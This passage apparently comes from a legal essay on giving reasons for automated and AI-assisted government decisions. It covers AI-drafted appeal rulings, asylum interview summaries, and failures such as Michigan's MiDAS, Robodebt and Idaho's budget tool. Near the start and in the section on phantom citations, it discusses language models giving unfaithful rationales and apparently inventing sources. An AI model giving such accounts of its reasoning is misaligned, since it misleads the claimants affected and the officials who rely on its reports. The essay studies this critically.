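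Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are out of date, but an organisation can repeat the experiments on whatever model it uses now. A platform could give its model the same post twice, adding in one version that 500 users had complained. If the verdict changes to removal and the written reasoning doesn't mention the complaints, the model has relied on something irrelevant and its reasoning is unfaithful. Finding no problem would rule out only the influences tested.

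### Drafts that wait for a signature

Public bodies that use a language model tend to have it prepare material for an official, who then decides or signs. They seldom propose to let it issue contested decisions alone.

Drawing on press reports, Pasquale (2025) recounts in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* that Nevada's employment department planned to use Google's Vertex AI Studio in unemployment appeals. The system would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend that the department approve, deny or modify the claim, and include its analysis. A human referee would sign and issue the decision if they agreed with it, or revise it if they disagreed, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

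This arrangement makes it easier for a referee to sign the draft than to disagree with it, which requires a rewrite and starts an investigation. The five minutes also seem too short for a real review, since an hour of speech runs to roughly 9,000 words and takes over half an hour to read. A referee who had conducted the hearing would remember some of it, but would still need to check what the draft said about the documents. Inadequate review is riskier on questions of fact, because American courts usually defer to the agency on them and might uphold a mistaken finding out of respect for a judgment the referee never made.

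Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses AI earlier in the process. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), a six-month investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, describes two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One answers caseworkers' questions about country policy and has been available to all of them since July 2025. The other summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, and the ministry extended it to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

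In the ministry's pilot, 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and officials withdrew them. The ministry's experts later checked 203 summaries from April to July 2026, about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22 per cent failed an initial assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed there too.

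*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. The second reviewers passed 26 of the 56 summaries they saw, so the experts evidently did not always agree about what was unfit. If only the 30 that failed at the second stage are counted, the failure rate is 15 per cent of the sample. If the sample was random, chance could move the 22 per cent failure rate by about six points either way, which would not bring it down to the pilot's 9 per cent. But the marking may have differed between the pilot and the later checks, so the tool has not necessarily become worse.

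The marking scheme is more worrying than the exact rate. A summary fails if the experts find it unhelpful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The experts also score whether it left out the most important facts, but according to Illingworth, a bad score for this alone cannot fail a summary. Omissions are also the hardest errors for a caseworker to notice, and the summaries in the pilot contained no references to the transcript passages they were based on.

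The Electronic Immigration Network reports the ministry's finding that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the policy search saved 37, with no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. Ministers also say that caseworkers still read every document. The 23 minutes were a 32 per cent saving on reviewing transcripts, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Caseworkers in the pilot therefore did not simply replace the transcript with the summary, although they apparently spent less time on the transcript.

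If a refusal letter reads "I have considered your interview and find your account inconsistent", but the inconsistency exists only in the AI summary, the stated reason is false and the caseworker may not know it. The claimant would struggle to discover this, because the ministry does not tell claimants about the AI or show them the summary. A legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group in March 2026 argued that fairness requires the ministry to do both. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the opinion also warned of decisions based on material errors of fact, since nothing required caseworkers to check the output against the source. Showing the claimant the summary would take less work than requiring such checks, because she knows what she said.

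### Sources that do not exist

When a decision cites a source that does not exist, nobody can have read that source. The citation is therefore unusually good evidence that the stated reasons are not what they seem, but it is weaker evidence that AI was used.

In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, the Federal Court set aside a decision to strip a man of his refugee status. Hungary had convicted him of harassing a former partner, and he said that the police force he once worked for had invented the charges. The refugee tribunal had to decide whether harassment was a "serious" crime. It quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that no such quotation existed in the court's rulings. Justice Grant said he would have overlooked a missing citation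 to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase of settled law, but not a nonexistent authority on the question that decided the case.

Nobody established that AI was involved. The subject never came up in court, and the man's lawyer told Mach that he thought the tribunal member had been careless with a large amount of case law. The tribunal tells its members not to use AI in their decisions. The ruling shows that a court can deal with invented authority without finding out where it came from.

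In the British case, a judge did raise the possibility of AI. The Law Platform, retelling a Guardian report of July 2026, describes a Moroccan woman who sought asylum with her child after an alleged forced marriage and years of abuse. The Home Office refused, citing a country policy note of July 2021 according to which Morocco offered women like her enough protection. Neither the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, nor the ministry's own policy team could find the note. The judge said that "no such CPIN has ever existed", using the ministry's abbreviation for these notes, and that the references bore "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence". The judge suspected that AI had been used but did not make a finding that it had, and the Home Office did not directly answer the suspicion.

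The ministry later produced a different, unpublished document. The court in *Ermakov* discouraged this kind of substitution, and the new document would not have helped much anyway, because it did not conclude that Morocco was generally safe for women facing such abuse.

Lawyers who appear before the same tribunal already face a stricter standard. Since the Upper Tribunal's decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), they must certify that the authorities they cite exist and support the point. A refusal letter could carry the same certificate for the evidence it cites. Looking up a document takes a few minutes, and an official who does so will at least have opened the evidence she says she relied on.

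### Whose reasons a signature adopts

Officials have long signed text that others wrote, such as ministers' letters drafted by civil servants and judgments that judges revise from their clerks' drafts. The law treats the words as the signatory's own, so it is not obvious why it should treat a machine's draft differently.

Pasquale argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas generative AI only predicts words and cannot feel what a refusal would do to someone. This argument depends partly on what models can do, and courts do not normally ask whether a drafter felt anything. Pasquale also points out that some laws require the decision-maker to think about the case personally. This argument is much stronger because it would hold even if the draft were excellent.

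His example is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian dispute about a bridge to Hindmarsh Island, where First Nations women considered the land sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary of important ones, and the judges held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett said the minister could have help finding out what the documents said, but had to evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel said that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view of them". Applied strictly, this would allow the Home Office to use its summaries as a guide to the transcript but not as a replacement for it, although British asylum law does not use the same statute.

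American law once came close to the same position. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though it allowed subordinates to sift the evidence. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said the parties should never have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached his decision. Officials still had to consider the evidence, but it became very hard to prove that they hadn't.

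*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that an Australian tax officer generated from a template and did not check before it went out. Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. The letter accepted a lump sum of about A$839,000 and said that this included the interest. He paid, but the tax office then demanded the interest as well. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest. The majority reasoned that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and that the officer had never concluded that the interest should be waived.

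Under the majority's test, the tax office is not bound by an official letter its software produced, even if the recipient trusted it. The test could also prevent review, because if a decision requires a mental process, the automated refusal in Case B might not count as one, and a court that can review only decisions could not review it. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own. This settles who is responsible, although the official did not actually think about the case.

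Signing a machine's draft should count as adopting its reasons only if the official has checked the facts against the evidence, understands each step and was genuinely free to decide otherwise. All three conditions are hard to prove from one file. Samaha, whom Pasquale cites, considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubted that anyone could define rubber-stamping well enough to verify it.

An agency could measure how often referees catch errors by planting flawed drafts among the real ones and withdrawing them before they reach claimants. Suppose one in ten ordinary drafts is wrong and referees correct 60 of every 100 planted errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 4 per cent of issued decisions will still be wrong. The test cannot show what a referee thought about a particular claimant, but a catch rate near zero would make it hard to argue that a referee's signature is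 evidence of meaningful review.

### Records made at the time

If late reasons are suspect and a signature proves little, an obvious remedy is a better record made at the time of the decision. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes that the record must be true. A reader with only the record and the sources it refers to must also be able to see why the authority decided as it did and how far the decision reaches, work through the decision again, and challenge it. The authority should make the record when it issues the decision, because a reader cannot tell an accurate later account from a rationalisation.

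Brandes then tested how much of this a computer can check. Starting from three invented records, he made 164 versions with one defect each and ran them through a validator, a program that checks whether a record has the required form. It rejected every version with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record with the claim, the rule, the limits and the route of challenge left empty. Better checks can catch some of these defects, but Brandes points out that a false record in the correct form would still pass them all.

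Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them, once the records were used to hold people accountable. He also cites work showing that a record written only by the organisation under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing. A tamper-proof log would show that nobody had altered an entry after it was written, but not that the entry was true in the first place, so it could still contain a language model's unfaithful rationale.

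Caputo would move much of the scrutiny from individual decisions to the system. An agency would keep a dossier on each model covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and would have to follow a new procedure when an update in effect changed the rule that the model applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. This would take less work than investigating every case, because one audit can cover thousands of decisions, and it would give agencies an incentive to run faithfulness tests. But a poor audit would not justify deference, and a system that passes overall can still have given one person a false reason.

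Records are most convincing when someone outside the organisation can test them. In Case B, a record with both payment dates, the start and end dates of the assessment period and the rule for adding wages would let the applicant repeat the calculation by hand. In Case A, an outside expert with the logged post and the same version of the classifier could confirm the score of 0.83. If the record also contained a language model's statement that the platform had considered the exception and found no condemnation, rerunning the classifier could not confirm that statement. The expert would have to establish that the language model processed the post before it was removed and that the model's answer could have stopped the removal.

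## Reasons for automated benefit decisions

When software has cut, refused or reclaimed people's benefits, few of them have received a record they could check by hand. Some got a figure with no reason, or an accusation too vague to answer. In other cases, the government used a method that officials could describe in a sentence but had no legal right to use, or kept its method secret. A duty to give reasons helps much more with some of these failures than with others.

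American courts start from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, in which the US Supreme Court treated welfare payments as property because anyone who meets the statutory conditions is entitled to them. The agency's notice must give the recipient what the Court called an "effective opportunity to defend", so judges ask whether she could use the notice to answer the agency's case.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court told judges to weigh three things when deciding what further procedure the Constitution requires: the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. If the safeguard is one more sentence in a letter that a computer already produces, the government would struggle to argue that it costs too much. *Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, but the Supreme Court has never held that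 a first-time applicant, like the woman in Case B, has the same constitutional right.

### A figure without a reason

In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli compares how legal systems would treat an invented restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille. She applies online for a COVID support payment and reads on the platform's next page that she does not qualify. She cannot correct or resubmit the form. When she asks the office, officials tell her the page was a formal refusal.

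In a real dispute of this kind in Amsterdam, the authority at first denied that its online response was a decision, which would have left the applicant with nothing to challenge, but the district court held that the response was a decision. If such a response counts as a decision, nearly all the legal systems compared would entitle Mrs Ratatouille to reasons, and few would treat a learning system differently from one with fixed rules.

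Conticelli also writes that every jurisdiction considers a fully automatic procedure unlawful, subject to exceptions, but the exceptions look large. Italian courts accept automated decisions as a legitimate way to make administration efficient, and Catalonia and Andalusia allow full automation where officials have no discretion. Article 22 of the GDPR, which the next section covers, also restricts such decisions without banning them outright. For a routine benefit with fixed conditions, the practical question is usually what information an automated refusal must include.

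Idaho's experience shows that even a full calculation may not be enough to explain a benefit decision. About 3,600 adults in Idaho with developmental disabilities, who could otherwise live in an institution, received care at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described how the state set each person's annual budget. An assessor visited, filled in a six-page inventory of needs and typed the answers into a form. Software then started from a fixed sum, the "constant", and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made other adjustments.

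In July 2011 the state changed the constant, the variables and their weights, and many budgets fell. According to Midpage, the notices gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower. Participants received copies of the inventory and the calculation, but these covered only the current year, so a participant could check every line of her calculation, find no mistake, and still not know whether the state had lowered the constant.

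Sixteen participants sued on behalf of the rest. The district court restored the old budgets, and in 2015 the federal appeal court agreed that the notices were inadequate, because people need enough detail to prepare a response. The state drafted a second notice, which the judge rejected for the same flaws, and then a third, which had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. Suppose a participant's budget fell because the assessor recorded that he could now dress himself. The notice was adequate if she had seen him do it. But she could tick the same box if she had relied on someone else's account, and he would not know whose account to dispute.

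Judge Winmill rejected this version too. He suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying a change, and that assessors be required to explain how they had verified it. He also wanted an explanation of any change that did not come from the assessment. This explanation matters most when the state alters its formula, because nothing about the participant has changed.

The lawsuit also uncovered how the state had built its budget tool. It began with the records of 3,512 participants and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. One of the remaining records gave a person a budget of $24 million. In the end the statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and one region was under-represented. Staff knew the tool needed recalculating every year but had not done it. (A manager said that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing during the lawsuit.)

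The department estimated that the tool would give 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little. While the department still let people ask for human reconsideration, staff raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the general error rate, because people with the worst budgets had the most reason to ask. Even so, the judge held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of their property arbitrarily. This was a separate breach of due process that a better letter would not have fixed.

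The judge also found the appeals process inadequate. Officials would raise a budget only for the person's "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they did not explain their refusals. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. He ordered the department to make sure that a competent person had agreed to help each participant before it confirmed a cut. Written reasons are of little use to a person who cannot read them, so a duty to write clearly would not have been a substitute for this help.

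### An accusation too vague to answer

Michigan's unemployment agency launched its MiDAS computer system in October 2013. When the system found a possible overpayment, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply in time, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the system determined that she had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

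*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, quotes the forms at length. The questionnaire began, "a question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim." It did not include the reason for the agency's suspicion or a warning that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. The later fraud notice read, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information".

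A second notice, which the agency sent at the same time, was much better because it explained the overpayment in enough detail for a claimant to respond. For example, it named the employer, gave the date on which the claimant had left the job and stated that she had left voluntarily. But leaving a job voluntarily is not evidence of fraud, which requires an intention to mislead. The agency stated only its conclusion about intention, and it had no further reasons to give because the system had inferred intention from an unanswered form or a ticked box.

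Many people never saw the questionnaire. The agency posted it to online accounts that were often dormant, according to the claimants' complaint, as reproduced in a 2019 appeal ruling on the Caselaw Access Project. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that Teddy Broe, who had stopped checking his account when his benefits ended, learned of the accusation too late to protest, and the agency took his tax refunds. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his refund anyway. It later accepted that neither man owed the money and paid them back.

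The commonly quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which reported on an early check of some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures. The state reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, for a total of about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent.

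These percentages measure wrong findings of fraud. In most of the reversed cases the person really had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The computer therefore identified overpayments considerably more accurately than intent, and the agency also explained its findings of overpayment better than its findings of intent. The reversal rate was lower, though still high at 44 per cent, in cases with an investigator. This suggests that human involvement helped, although the agency may have referred a different kind of case to its staff.

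The federal judge held that the questionnaires fell well short of what due process requires. The judge thought the agency gained almost nothing by hiding its grounds and could have added a basic reason to its standard form at little cost. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit then ended the claims against the two remaining officials without deciding whether the forms were lawful. Only four claimants were left by then. None of them had lost a current benefit, and each had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money. The appeal judges thought no earlier case had made it clear to officials that this was inadequate. Citing MiDAS as a ruling that vague automated notices are unconstitutional is therefore risky, because the strongest statement to that effect comes from a trial court decision that did not survive appeal.

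The claimants did better in the state courts. In 2022 Michigan's highest court held, by four to three, that people could claim money damages from the state for a breach of its own due process clause. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), which about 3,000 people shared (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The agency had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases on its own in August 2015, after staff warned that the computer was finding fraud too often.

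### A clear method that was unlawful

One of Michigan's mistakes was to take the quarterly earnings employers reported and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest then appeared to have earned wages while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in an interim batch of cases to this averaging. The U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed the practice by then.

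Between 2015 and 2019, under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with the annual totals that employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed and the person did not supply better evidence, officials or software divided the annual total by 26 to get an income for each fortnight. But entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

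An invented example shows the effect. A man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. His annual total is A$26,000, so averaging gives

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the system calculates that the government overpaid him by 0.50 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 in each fortnight on benefit, or A$5,850 in all, even though he owes nothing.

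The letters asked people to check their annual income online. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and found the letters unclear. It recommended telling people plainly that the department would average their income if they did not enter the details. The department had not proved the debts, and in effect it left people to disprove them, though many could not easily find payslips from several years before.

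In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded the case and the Federal Court declared invalid a debt based on averaged annual income. The average could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato had earned too much in any particular fortnight, so no evidence supported the debt. In 2021 the same court approved a settlement for the wider group. The government had used averaging to claim more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected, paid A$112 million in compensation and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

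A proper duty to give reasons might have stopped it. The Australian rule requires written reasons to refer to the evidence behind the findings, so an honest statement to the man in the example would have read: "We find that you earned A$1,000 in the fortnight ending 14 March. Our evidence is your income for the whole year, divided by 26." Most readers would see that the evidence does not support the finding, and an official who had to sign the statement might have seen it too.

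But the scheme continued even after people saw the problem. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, held in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, which would have risked a binding ruling, and kept averaging other people's income for more than two years. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few other claimants could learn of them. Good reasons would probably have helped more individuals win, but ending the practice required a court ruling that the government could not treat as applying to only one person.

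Robodebt also differs from the British case about two paydays in one month. In that case, the regulations required the calculation, and the court held the regulations irrational. In Australia, the legislation was sound, but the department did not follow it. A refusal letter that says "we calculated your income in this way" could describe either situation, and a claimant can't tell which unless she knows which rule the office relied on.

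### Reasons nobody could check

The participants in Idaho also had limited access to the 20-page booklet on which much of the calculation depended. In it, the assessor scored how well a person could, for example, copy a circle or ask for food, and then transferred the scores by hand to three worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing, because its publisher feared losing sales. Judge Winmill asked how anyone could prove an error in a booklet that the state had kept out of the hearing. He thought a protective order and access to the scoring pages alone would deal with most of the publisher's concern.

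The settlement that followed let each participant copy the completed scoring book, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. It also required a new budget tool, and the state chose one whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual. A magistrate judge, quoted by the ACLU of Idaho, said that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt. It had missed a June 2022 deadline and still had no new tool, fourteen years after the original cuts. Agencies that buy such software would do well to settle what they may disclose before signing the contract.

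The Dutch government defended the secrecy of its SyRI system on a different ground, arguing that fraudsters would adapt if it disclosed the risk model or the indicators. SyRI combined data from many public bodies, on matters such as work, benefits, tax and housing, to identify people who might be committing fraud. A flag did not stop anyone's benefit, but it could lead to an investigation. The government did not tell people that the system had flagged them.

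In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. However, they had not seen the model, so they could not check the government's claim that the system was fairly simple. They also could not rule out that it discriminated, which was a particular worry because authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal. The judges did not have to decide what reasons a flagged person should get, because the case was about privacy. But a court that cannot verify a system's logic could hardly assess reasons that depend on it.

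An earlier Dutch case concerned environmental permits rather than benefits. When granting these permits, authorities used AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit on protected nature areas. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, warned that people who could not see how such a program worked would be at a disadvantage against the government. It required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time, in an accessible form and without waiting for a request. This duty is stronger than a right to ask, since a person who has received only a result may not know what to ask for.

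The Italian Council of State went further in April 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools. Some were sent far from home to posts they had not requested, and no one could tell them why. The court accepted automation in principle, but held that an algorithm making such decisions is in substance an administrative rule, so people must be able to know it and judges must be able to review it. The authority must also explain the legal rule behind the technical formula. In December 2019 the same court added that a human must be able to check and correct the result, and that a supplier's commercial secrets do not override the duty of transparency. Conticelli reports that Italian law may treat the source code as an administrative document, though an authority can offer explanatory notes where access to the code is too difficult.

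In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to disclose the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to decide whether a customer qualifies for a discount on social grounds. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, had found that the program was refusing people who qualified, including some widowed pensioners, and it asked for the code in 2018. The government offered less than the code, and lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court held that citizens have a strong interest in checking a program that applies the law to them, and that the government's ownership of the code and general worries about security did not outweigh that interest.

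If an office writes "we apply the income limit for your type of household", a programmer can check in the code whether it does so for a widow, which the explanation alone cannot show. The individual applicant gains much less from the code directly. Access to code differs among the legal systems that Conticelli compares. Estonia would probably publish such a program as open source, while American courts generally protect a private developer's secrets. Publishing the rules and letting an outside organisation test the code seems a sensible division of labour, because Civio could find a pattern of wrong refusals that no single applicant would have noticed.

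### What a duty to give reasons would have exposed

| Failure | Example | Would the duty have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | Idaho's 2011 budget notices | Yes, because the omission is visible in the letter |
| Reasons too thin to contest | Michigan's fraud notices | Yes, if the agency must state the facts behind the accusation |
| Clear reasons resting on an unlawful rule | Robodebt | Partly, if the agency must state its evidence and legal basis |
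| Reasons nobody can verify | SyRI and Idaho's scoring booklet | No, unless people can also inspect the method |

Even a "yes" in the table depends on somebody enforcing the duty. Idaho's notices were plainly deficient, but fixing them took a class action, and the judge was still correcting the wording nearly five years later.

Individual letters would not have revealed some of the worst defects, such as the poor data behind Idaho's tool or Michigan's overall error rate. The same was true in the Dutch child benefits scandal. To find such defects, someone has to test the system and count its mistakes. Courts can order this, as Judge Winmill did, but usually only after the harm is done.

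The two kinds of check are connected, though. If the Michigan agency had been required to state its evidence of intent in each notice, its programmers would have had to find a database field containing that evidence. No such field existed, and they would have discovered this while designing the template, before the first notice went out.

### Canada's graded duty

The Canadian government tries to find such gaps in advance. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Treasury Board policy issued in 2019 and last revised in June 2025, applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. A department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects. The score puts the system at one of four levels, from little impact at level I to very high and possibly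 irreversible impact at level IV.

The duty to explain increases with the system's level. Under the scale adopted in 2019, a department with a level I system need only explain common results in general terms, for example on a website. At level II, it must explain an individual refusal when the person asks. At levels III and IV, it must send the explanation with the refusal. The Treasury Board revised the directive in 2023 to specify what a full explanation contains: the system's role in the decision, the data and its source, the criteria, the output and how to interpret it, and a justification of the decision with the main factors behind it. The explanation must also tell the person how to challenge the result.

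This list separates explanation from justification, which few other rules do. A department that tells a claimant "your income was €1,800 and the limit is €1,400" would also have to identify the wage data and explain how the program processed them.

The grading is harder to defend. It makes sense to test a system more if it can do more harm, but a department assesses the system as a whole, and the consequences of one refusal depend on the person. A modest benefit might be rated moderate-impact because most people can wait for a correction, but the applicant in Case B might need it for the month's rent. If she has to ask for reasons, she must first suspect that something is wrong, and a total with no payment dates gives her little cause to. When a computer fills in the letter, sending the explanation to everyone costs almost no more than sending it only to those who ask.

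The directive is a policy, so it does not by itself give a refused applicant a right to sue. The ordinary law still applies, and a Canadian court would ask whether the reasons were reasonable under *Vavilov*, including whether they reflected what was at stake for her.

### A notice for Case B

The cases suggest what the refusal in Case B should contain. The left column below is the whole notice, and the right column explains each part. The example assumes that the assessment period ran from 1 to 31 March and that the rules let an official move a payment to another month.

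| Text of the notice | What it is for |
|---|---|
| We have refused your claim because we counted €1,800 of income for 1 to 31 March. The limit is €1,400 a month. | Gives the decision, the limit and the figure that decided it |
| We counted two wage payments: €900 on 1 March and €900 on 29 March. Your employer reported both. | Lets her correct a wrong entry, and shows her at once that the office has counted two paydays |
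| Under regulation [number], we normally count wages in the period when you receive them. We have not checked which month's work each payment was for. | States the legal premise, so that she or an adviser can dispute it, and admits what the office did not look into |
| A computer program made this decision. No official has looked at your claim. | Tells her that nobody has yet considered the point she may want to make |
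| If either payment was for work in another month, send us the payslip by [date]. An official will look at it and can change the decision. | Names the evidence that could alter the result, and a person with the power to alter it |
| You can also appeal to [tribunal] by [date], even if our figures are correct. | Makes clear that she can challenge the rule as well as the arithmetic |

The notice is about 120 words long, and the program already has all the information in it that varies between applicants. It shows where the figure came from, which avoids Idaho's mistake, and it states facts that the applicant can respond to, which avoids Michigan's.

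If the rules do not let officials move a payment, the office cannot honestly invite her to send a payslip. It would have to write: "We cannot move a payment to another month, even if your employer paid you early." The notice would still be adequate, and the woman, who earns €900 a month, would still have no benefit. But she would know that another payslip will not help and that her objection is to the regulation itself. The manager who approved that sentence for the template would also have known, before the first refusal went out, that the system can refuse people because they were paid twice in one month.

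## The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Suppose the office in Case B refuses the claim with a notice that gives only the total and the limit. The applicant can use both administrative law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to find out more. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over information about them, including her wages and paydays. It binds the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use the information. A controller can be a company or a public body, so the same provisions cover a benefits office, a credit agency and a social media platform.

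### How the provisions fit together

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on legislation instead.

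Articles 13 to 15 use the same wording to require a controller that takes Article 22 decisions to tell the person so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing for her. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. The office in Case B must comply with both, because the applicant fills in a form and her employer reports her wages. The controller must provide the information under these two articles without being asked, whereas under Article 15 the person has to request it, which she can do after the decision.

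The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, not in any of these articles. The recital lists the safeguards that automated decisions should have, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret an EU law but create no obligations by themselves. Much of the argument about the GDPR has been over whether the binding articles contain a similar right.

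The information duties are only certain to apply if the decision falls under Article 22, so the meanings of "solely automated" and "significant" matter. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if a human routinely approves the computer's result without any real influence on it. The guidelines give the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. Case B therefore falls under Article 22, since no official looked at the claim. Case A is less certain because losing one post may not affect the user enough. However, a Dutch court has applied Article 22 to hidden limits on an account's visibility.

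The answer to a request under Article 15 may also come too late to help with an appeal. The controller normally has a month to answer, and the applicant may have only a month to appeal against the refusal. Applicants would not have to wait for reasons if the notice itself gave them.

### The 2017 debate

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the binding text required only a general description of how an automated system works, not an explanation of individual decisions. A bank, for example, can describe its scoring system before anyone applies for a loan, but it can explain why it rejected a particular person only after scoring the application.

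Wachter and her colleagues based their argument mainly on wording and timing. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, and at that point there is usually no decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which also suggests future ones. The drafting history supported this reading, because legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in the articles but included one only in the recital. Wachter and her colleagues did not think this was a good outcome and wanted legislators to add the missing right.

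Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, which depends on what she needs it for. The GDPR gives her a right to contest the decision, and she can hardly do that without knowing why it went against her. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated. A fixed model gives the same output for the same input, so someone who understands the system well and has the person's data can work out her result.

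Selbst and Powles are right about Case B, where anyone with the counting rule and the two payment dates can reproduce the €1,800 figure. Their second argument is weaker for a large classifier, because nobody can follow the classifier's calculation by hand and a general description would leave most individual results unexplained. The argument about purpose does not have this weakness.

National courts tended towards the narrower reading. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes rulings in which Austria's Federal Administrative Court and an appeal court in Amsterdam required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases. He shows that this may not help a particular person, since a model that generally gives income half the weight might still have rejected her because of her credit history.

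### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

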